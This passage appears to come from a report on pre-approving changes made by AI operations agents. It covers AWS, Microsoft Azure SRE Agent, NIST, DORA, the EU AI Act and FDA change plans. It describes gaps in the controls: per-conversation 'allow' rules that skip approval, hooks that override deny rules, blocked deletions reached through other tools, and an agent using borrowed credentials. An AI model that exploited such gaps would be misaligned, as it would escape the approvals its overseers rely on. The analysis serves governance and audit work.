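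AWS closed Change Manager to new customers on 7 November 2025. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS advises others to consider products from its partners. AWS gives no reason beyond "careful consideration". InfoQ (2025) described the wider round of closures as a decision to consolidate products and drop those that few customers had adopted. Even if few customers had adopted Change Manager, that would be little evidence of whether pre-approved changes are safe, because customers may have preferred to manage changes in a product they already had.

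### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports what it did.

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* gives the example of a 3:47 a.m. alert about a program using 94% of its memory. The agent finds no recent software release and notes that a restart solved a similar problem before. In Review mode it proposes a restart, a person approves, and memory use falls to 42%. In Autonomous mode the agent would have restarted the program at once. A restart is sensible to try, but a single earlier success is very weak evidence that it will work, because by the calculation for clean runs it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

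Customers set the mode separately for each scheduled task and each response plan. A response plan tells the agent how to handle a kind of incident, so choosing Autonomous mode for one approves a type of work in advance. The type is broader than in a standard change, because whoever chose Autonomous mode didn't approve a particular remedy. The agent decides on the remedy after investigating, which Microsoft presents as an advantage over scripts, since the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and a larger server in another.

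Microsoft's default settings could mislead a customer into believing that a person will approve each change. A new agent starts in Review mode, but new response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, and the agent's setting applies only where a plan or task has none. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so customers have to change the Autonomous default to follow its advice.

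Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for patterns the customer always approves. This is a reasonable way to find candidates for advance approval, but not to assess them. A fault that occurs once a day would produce 28 approvals in four weeks. Even if all 28 changes worked, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. People may also have approved some changes out of habit, so the customer should check what happened after each one.

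### Who may approve and grant permissions at Microsoft

Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions in Review mode. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends this role for managers of operations teams, cloud administrators and people who lead incident response. Engineers who diagnose faults get the Standard User role, which lets them request changes but not approve them. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager approves it.

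The roles separate requester from approver only if different people hold them. Whoever creates an agent automatically becomes its Administrator, and Administrators can also give it instructions. Microsoft mentions no rule against Administrators approving changes they requested, whereas GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of Copilot's code.

A third role, Author, lets people write response plans but not approve actions. However, a plan's settings include the run mode, so an Author can apparently write a plan whose actions need no approval. That is a much larger decision than approving one restart, so a company would do well to have an Administrator review each plan that uses Autonomous mode.

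Approval doesn't give Microsoft's SRE Agent access. According to Microsoft, the agent starts with read-only permission, and an Owner or User Access Administrator must grant it more. If the agent lacks the rights for a command, it can ask to borrow a person's. Only an SRE Agent Administrator can agree, and the result names the person who lent the rights. This also applies in Autonomous mode, so a person must still decide whether to lend the agent rights it lacks. Lending rights is riskier than approving an action the agent can already perform, because the Administrator may have access to far more than the agent was meant to reach.

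Microsoft blocks some actions in every mode. The agent can't run Azure commands that delete or remove things, or any command for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. This would have prevented an agent from deleting a whole Azure environment through those commands, but an agent may still be able to perform a blocked action with a different tool. Microsoft's engineers write that they recently closed one such gap.

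Customers can add rules for individual tools, and some of these weaken the approval step. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes three kinds of rule:

- A "deny" rule blocks the tool. Only an administrator can create one.
- An "ask" rule makes the agent wait for approval in Review mode, but has no such effect in Autonomous mode.
- An "allow" rule lets the tool run immediately, even in Review mode. Any user can add one for a single conversation.

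Suppose an engineer with the Standard User role wants to restart a server and no Administrator is available. She can't approve the restart, but she can apparently add a rule that allows the restart tool in her conversation, and the agent will then restart the server. Microsoft suggests such rules as a temporary override for the engineer on duty. That may be justified in an emergency, but it lets people who lack the authority to approve a change bypass approval.

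Administrators can close this gap with a hook, which is a script or language model that checks each request before the other rules apply. If the hook returns "ask", the agent has to wait for a user's approval, even in Autonomous mode and even if someone has allowed the tool. A hook could also apply limits like those in the debug-log template, for example by requiring approval for any change that affects more than one server. Its author has to be careful, because a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a "deny" rule.

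Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds a rule or a hook, the agent can still send emails and post messages without approval, so it could send confidential log entries to the wrong person.

Microsoft's engineers want to reduce the number of approvals on their own systems. Their post on closing gaps describes a rule that lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve changes, and blocks deletions. They consider this rule safe but crude because it treats all changes alike. They are building a separate check that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The check would let the agent restart a test server that has clearly stopped responding, but a person would have to approve the restart if the server were critical or a piece of evidence were missing. This check resembles Google's gateway, and the engineers call it the least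 settled part of their design.

At its Ignite conference in 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent would have its own identity in Entra, the company's system for managing accounts, and could investigate problems on AWS and Google Cloud. Run modes and tool rules still apply there, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*. A new version for one Azure service can't change anything and asks the user before it reads any data.

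### Evidence of use

Documentation can show that a control exists, but not whether it works. Google has published the most careful measurements, but they cover tools that help people investigate incidents. In a controlled comparison, an aid that suggests a likely cause to the engineer reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that gather the relevant data reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support. With both tools, a person still decides what to do, so the results are not evidence about letting agents act without approval. If anything, they show that a team can shorten incidents considerably while people continue to approve every remedy.

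Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents. They don't report how often its mitigations worked, how many of them ran at level 3, or how often the gateway sent a request back to a person.

Microsoft has published larger numbers, but they are hard to reconcile. In March 2026, it reported that its own agents had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and were saving over 20,000 hours of engineers' time a month. In April, it reported the same number of incidents as "handled autonomously" over nine months, with more than 50,000 hours saved in total. At 20,000 hours a month, saving 50,000 hours would take only two and a half months. Most of the savings may have been recent, or Microsoft may have counted them differently in the two reports.

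Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the figures had grown to more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. The 50% may be the rate for the best service rather than the average. The claim also fits poorly with the engineers' statement that every change on their systems waits for a person's approval, although their post is undated. Many of the incidents may have needed no change, for example because the alert was false or the fault cleared by itself. Without a separate count of changes, readers can't tell how many were made without approval.

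Zafin (2026), a Microsoft customer that supplies software to banks, reports in a short notice that Azure SRE Agent cut the time needed to sort and classify incidents from hours to minutes. The agents collect evidence and recommend actions before engineers get involved. The notice is partly publicity, since it refers readers to a Microsoft post that quotes a Zafin executive. It also describes diagnosis and advice, as Google's two measurements do, and gives no results for changes that ran without approval.

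CloudFix gives a first-hand account of using AWS's Change Manager to start and track automated fixes in its customers' accounts. It is now moving these fixes to Systems Manager's automation tool, which runs them directly. CloudFix tells customers that the fixes will stay the same. But Change Manager also supplied the templates, approvers and freeze rules, so customers who relied on those will need to add an approval step elsewhere. CloudFix gives no failure rates from before the move, and ServiceNow publishes no results in its descriptions of the three change agents.

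To judge advance approval, a company would need to know how many changes ran under it, how many of those did harm, and how often similar changes did harm when a person approved each one. None of the four companies has published these numbers. Google probably could, since it stores a record of every run of AI Operator.

### The four arrangements compared

The entries for ServiceNow, AWS and Microsoft describe what the products permit, and a customer can make most of them stricter.

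| | Google | ServiceNow | AWS Change Manager | Microsoft Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may request | Mitigations on the gateway's list | Nothing directly; it drafts templates and plans, and suggests existing templates | Any runbook that the template permits, if the customer lets an agent submit requests | Any Azure change within its permissions, except deletions and Key Vault commands |
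| Who approves | An engineer for critical operations; software for minor incidents | A change manager for templates | Template reviewers, if the customer requires them; request reviewers unless approval is automatic | An Administrator in Review mode; nobody in Autonomous mode |
| What one approval covers | One action at level 2; a kind of situation at level 3 | A type of change, once the template is in force | A type of change with automatic approval; otherwise one request | One action in Review mode; a response plan or scheduled task in Autonomous mode |
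| What brings back individual approval | High risk, an unusual state of the system, a failed check, or staff withdrawing level 3 | Choosing a normal or emergency change instead of a template | A change freeze, or an access rule against automatic approval | A switch to Review mode, a hook that requires approval, or a missing permission |
| Published results | Thousands of incidents, without success rates; faster mitigation with diagnostic aids | None for these agents | None from AWS; CloudFix confirms that it used the tool | Incident counts and hours saved, without separate figures for unapproved changes |

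## Do laws, standards and auditors accept approval given in advance?

On 14 October the gateway deleted 340 debug logs from web-04 without asking anyone. Okafor had approved the template two days earlier, but he never saw the list of files. An auditor who asks who approved the deletion will be given his name, but may object that approving the template did not amount to approving the deletion. The main rules on changes to computer systems don't settle this directly, so the answer depends largely on how one reads them.

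### Does every change need its own approver?

The objection to advance approval is that separation of duties applies to the individual transaction. UpGuard's *AC-5*, a security company's explanation of an American standard, interprets the rule to mean that one individual can't both initiate and approve a sensitive transaction. On a strict reading, someone other than the agent has to consider each deletion. Whoever writes a template in October also can't foresee conditions in December, and Okafor didn't foresee the intruder on web-02.

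Payments show why the objection is serious. Suppose a manager tells a clerk that invoices under £500 need no approval. The clerk invents a supplier and enters a £499 invoice every working day. After 250 working days he has taken £124,750, and every payment was within the limit. The manager authorised a type of payment but left the clerk to choose the supplier, the amount and the number of invoices.

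The same manager could tell the bank to pay the office rent every month. Nobody would then approve the December payment separately. Few auditors would mind, because the manager has already fixed the landlord's account, the amount and the date, which leaves the clerk nothing to misuse.

Despite the objection, a person can authorise a type of change in advance if she sets its limits, the requester can't alter those limits, and a separate program checks each run against them and records the run. With the debug-log template, the agent chooses only the server and the time, so the approval is close to the rent payment. An agent in the Autonomous mode of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent chooses its own remedy, so it is more like the clerk.

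The reply fails if the same person writes and approves the limits, as Virginia Tech's standard seems to allow for low-risk procedures. It also fails if nobody reads the records, because nobody would notice the invented supplier appearing in the accounts every day. It only partly answers the point about foresight. Limits keep most surprises small, but on web-02 the evidence disappeared even though every limit held. If a company couldn't accept such a mistake, a person should approve each run.

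An approver should also work out the total that an advance approval allows. The debug-log template allows one run of up to 20 GB per day on each of 12 servers for 92 days, so Okafor authorised up to 1,104 runs and about 22 terabytes of deletions. The agent will probably use less than a tenth of that, but if the company lets him approve only small deletions, the total may exceed his authority even though no single run does.

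### NIST's controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies, which many companies also use. Most entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, the organisation identifies the duties it needs to separate and sets access rights to match. NIST describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles" and doesn't mention transactions. UpGuard's reading is a sensible policy, but each organisation can decide whether to adopt it.

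In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. In a company with a gateway, then, whoever sets the disk agent's permissions should not be able to edit the gateway's log.

Control CM-3, on configuration changes, gives the objection more support. It requires the organisation to review proposed changes and approve or disapprove them, explicitly considering their effects on security and privacy. A strict assessor could treat every clean-up as a proposed change that needs its own decision.

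CM-3 lets the company decide which types of change to control, so it could answer that deleting old logs is not one of them because it doesn't alter how a server is set up. That answer would not work for a standard change that alters the number of database connections. The company could also argue that the template is the proposed change. NIST counts changes to operational procedures among the changes to control, so on this view Okafor approved a new procedure on 12 October and the gateway has followed it since. This argument is better because it keeps the clean-up under review instead of exempting it.

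An optional addition to CM-3 is harder to reconcile with templates. It calls for software that notifies the approvers of each proposed change, asks for their approval, highlights requests that nobody has answered in time, and blocks the change until it has the "designated approvals". A company might count Okafor's signature on the template as the designated approval, but the steps seem to describe a person answering a request.

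Perhaps only a few organisations need to resolve this. FedRAMP, the programme that sets security requirements for cloud services used by US federal agencies, sorts services into classes. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* applies CM-3 to Classes C and D, but the addition only to Class D, which has the most controls. A supplier in Class D should ask its assessor before relying on templates.

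NIST also requires qualified people to analyze each change's effects on security and privacy before anyone makes the change. The debug-log template was weak here because the company had thought about disk space and the lawyers, but apparently not about the value of debug logs after a break-in. For Classes C and D, FedRAMP requires the group that oversees changes to include security and privacy representatives. A security specialist might have insisted on keeping the copies for several months instead of seven days, which would have saved the evidence on web-02.

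Under NIST control CM-5, only qualified and authorised individuals may access a system to initiate changes. NIST lists workflow automation and fixed change windows among the ways to enforce this, and a gateway that holds the credentials fits that description well. The related control on least privilege covers processes acting on behalf of users as well as the users, so it applies to an agent that works for an engineer.

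Advance approval cannot satisfy dual authorisation, an optional part of CM-5. Dual authorisation requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change, and both must be able to tell whether it correctly carries out what the organisation approved. FedRAMP does not require this for any of its classes, so each organisation can decide whether to use it. If the shop applied it to the database of customer orders, the agent could not run standard changes there.

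### Financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It is unrelated to the DORA research group, which studies software teams. Article 17 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which contains the detailed rules on changes, requires firms to have mechanisms to ensure that the functions that approve changes are independent of those that request and implement them.

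This applies to all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters. A bank can't avoid it by calling a change minor, because the preamble warns that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". Article 17 has no separate category for standard changes either.

However, the independence rule only restricts who approves a change, not when. If an independent function approves a template that the requesting agent can't edit, the bank has a good argument that every run has independent approval. A supervisor could still disagree, since nothing in the article confirms that one approval may cover many runs.

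An agent clearly breaks the rule if it approves a deletion it makes itself, and so does a manager who approves a template she wrote for her own team's agent. The agent may both request a change and carry it out, because the rule only requires approval to be separate from those two roles. The rule also refers to functions rather than people, so it doesn't expressly forbid a second agent from being the approver. But the aim stated in the preamble is objective evaluation, which two copies of one model reading the same files would hardly provide.

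It is less clear whether two engineers on the same team count as separate functions. The research on software teams favoured approval by a peer close to the work, but a cautious bank may prefer someone from another department. Templates make this conflict easier to resolve, because the other department can review a template once instead of reviewing every clean-up. If each review took a week, reviewing every clean-up would make the agent useless.

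The rest of Article 17 requires much of what a good template already contains, including the purpose and scope of the change, its expected outcome, a way to recover if it fails, and its effect on existing security measures. The gateway would have to add the time of each run. Firms under simplified rules have a shorter article on changes, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, but they too must record all changes to their systems.

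Article 17 also requires firms to have procedures for approving emergency changes after making them, which Virginia Tech would call acknowledging them. The regulation therefore allows approval to be separated in time from the change. This supports advance approval only slightly, because late approval is allowed for urgent changes and most standard changes aren't urgent.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

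Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that helps to control an electricity network might therefore count as high-risk, while one that clears debug logs for an online shop almost certainly would not.

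Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias may explain some careless approvals.

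The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a particular face in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although the law can exempt some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Since the Act requires individual confirmation for this one kind of system, it would be hard to argue that the general wording implies the same requirement for all the others.

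A company whose agent did count as high-risk would still have to design its standard changes carefully. A control like Google's "Red Button" lets people interrupt a system, but it won't help if a deletion takes one second and nobody is watching. A delay before a change becomes permanent, like the seven days in the debug-log template, gives people time to reverse what the agent did.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, there will be no enforcement to show how strictly regulators read the article.

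### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving changes in advance. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer normally has to submit a new application when a software modification could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. That is a heavy burden for a company that retrains its AI software every few months.

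The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application for the device. According to the 2024 text of the guidance, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and should assess the modifications' impact. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make the listed modifications without a new submission for each.

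For example, a company might make a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and expect to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan might allow any new version that finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 test scans, raises no more false alarms than the old version, and works equally well with each make of scanner. The company couldn't release a version under the plan if it found only 93% of the strokes, and the plan wouldn't cover changing the program to look for tumours as well.

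The manufacturer has to stay within the plan and document what it does. It also has duties on labelling and quality systems, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the final guidance added a section on version control, which the 2023 draft lacked.

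A plan of this kind is much like a standard change. In both, someone with authority approves a defined type of change, together with its tests and limits, and anything outside those limits needs a new decision. But the FDA is more independent than Okafor, because it has no operational or commercial interest in the change.

A standard change repeats one procedure, so its approvers can rely on past runs. Each modification under an FDA plan, however, creates a new version of the device with no history of use, so the plan relies on testing each version before patients depend on it. A manufacturer can spend weeks on those tests, but an agent may have only minutes to act when a disk is nearly full.

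The plan is also a weaker precedent for unattended agents than it first appears. The regulator no longer decides on each change, but people at the manufacturer presumably still look at the test results and decide whether to release the new version. When the gateway runs the clean-up on web-04, nobody reviews it until afterwards. The FDA's procedure shows that a regulator concerned with patients' safety will authorise changes in advance, but not that such changes are safe without someone checking each result.

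The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. These systems normally need a new conformity assessment, the check that they meet the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Under the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider defined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. For many high-risk systems the provider carries out that assessment itself, so the company that proposes the future changes may also approve them, whereas the FDA's procedure separates those roles.

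### What an auditor needs from one run

Financial auditors probably don't care about old debug logs, but they would care about a standard change that let an agent load new tax rates into the billing program, since one wrong rate would affect every later invoice. A sensible template would automate the loading but have a person approve the rates.

An auditor would examine the template before examining the runs. They would find out who wrote it, who approved it and who could have changed it since, just as they would check who could have changed a code repository's review requirements.

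The auditor can then test the runs. Suppose there were 92 in three months and two broke the template's limits. If she picks 25 at random, the chance that she misses both is (67 × 66) ÷ (92 × 91), or about 53%. But every record has the same fields, so a program can compare all 92 with the template in seconds. This is an advantage over individual approval, because no program can check whether Okafor was paying attention each of the 92 times he pressed "approve".

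The gateway's records leave out any change that bypassed the gateway, so the auditor also has to start from the servers' own history and look for a matching record of each change. If the servers show 95 clean-ups and the gateway recorded 92, three had no approval of any kind.

For the run on web-04, she would need roughly the following. The details come from the made-up template.

| Question | Record | Where it should come from |
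|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The disk agent, under its own account, with its model version | The gateway's login record |
| Who authorised this type of change? | M. Okafor, who signed the template on 12 October 2026 | The catalogue, with every earlier version |
| Did the template apply? | Disk 88% full; no open security incident; debug logs not on the lawyers' list | Measurements and lists that the agent can't edit |
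| What was it going to delete? | 340 named files, 14 GB in total | The dry run |
| What ran? | `clean-debug-logs`, version 1.4, with a matching digest | The gateway |
| What happened? | 340 files gone; disk 74% full after ten minutes; shop taking orders | The monitoring program |
| Could anyone have undone it? | Copies kept until 21 October, and the date of the last test of the recovery script | The holding storage and the test record |
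| Has anyone checked it since? | Brandt's findings, if this run was in her sample | Brandt's review |

The table omits the agent's own explanation because it is not evidence that the limits held. The company may still want to keep the explanation, because it can help an engineer trace a fault.

The European Commission's rules for financial firms would require several of these safeguards. Firms must log events related to change management, protect the logs against tampering and deletion, and detect when logging fails. They must also be able to identify the people and systems that access their information, and must limit shared accounts as far as possible. The agent in the original disk case borrowed an engineer's credentials, which would make it very difficult to identify, though the fuller record that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for would help.

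Firms must also synchronise their systems' clocks, because an error of a few minutes can make a forbidden change look permitted. Suppose the security team opened an incident on web-04 at 09:12 and the gateway recorded the deletion at 09:10. If the gateway's clock was five minutes slow, the deletion happened at 09:15, when the template no longer allowed it.

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its records of changes. For advance approvals, the retention period should start when the template ends, not when Okafor signs it. Otherwise, the company may discard his approval while the agent is still using it.

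Even with complete records, an auditor who arrives in March can confirm that the script deleted the 340 files on the list but not what they contained. She can't work that out from file names or digests, and the copies have been gone since October. The company could keep a few randomly chosen files from each run for a year so that she can open them and check whether they were debug logs.
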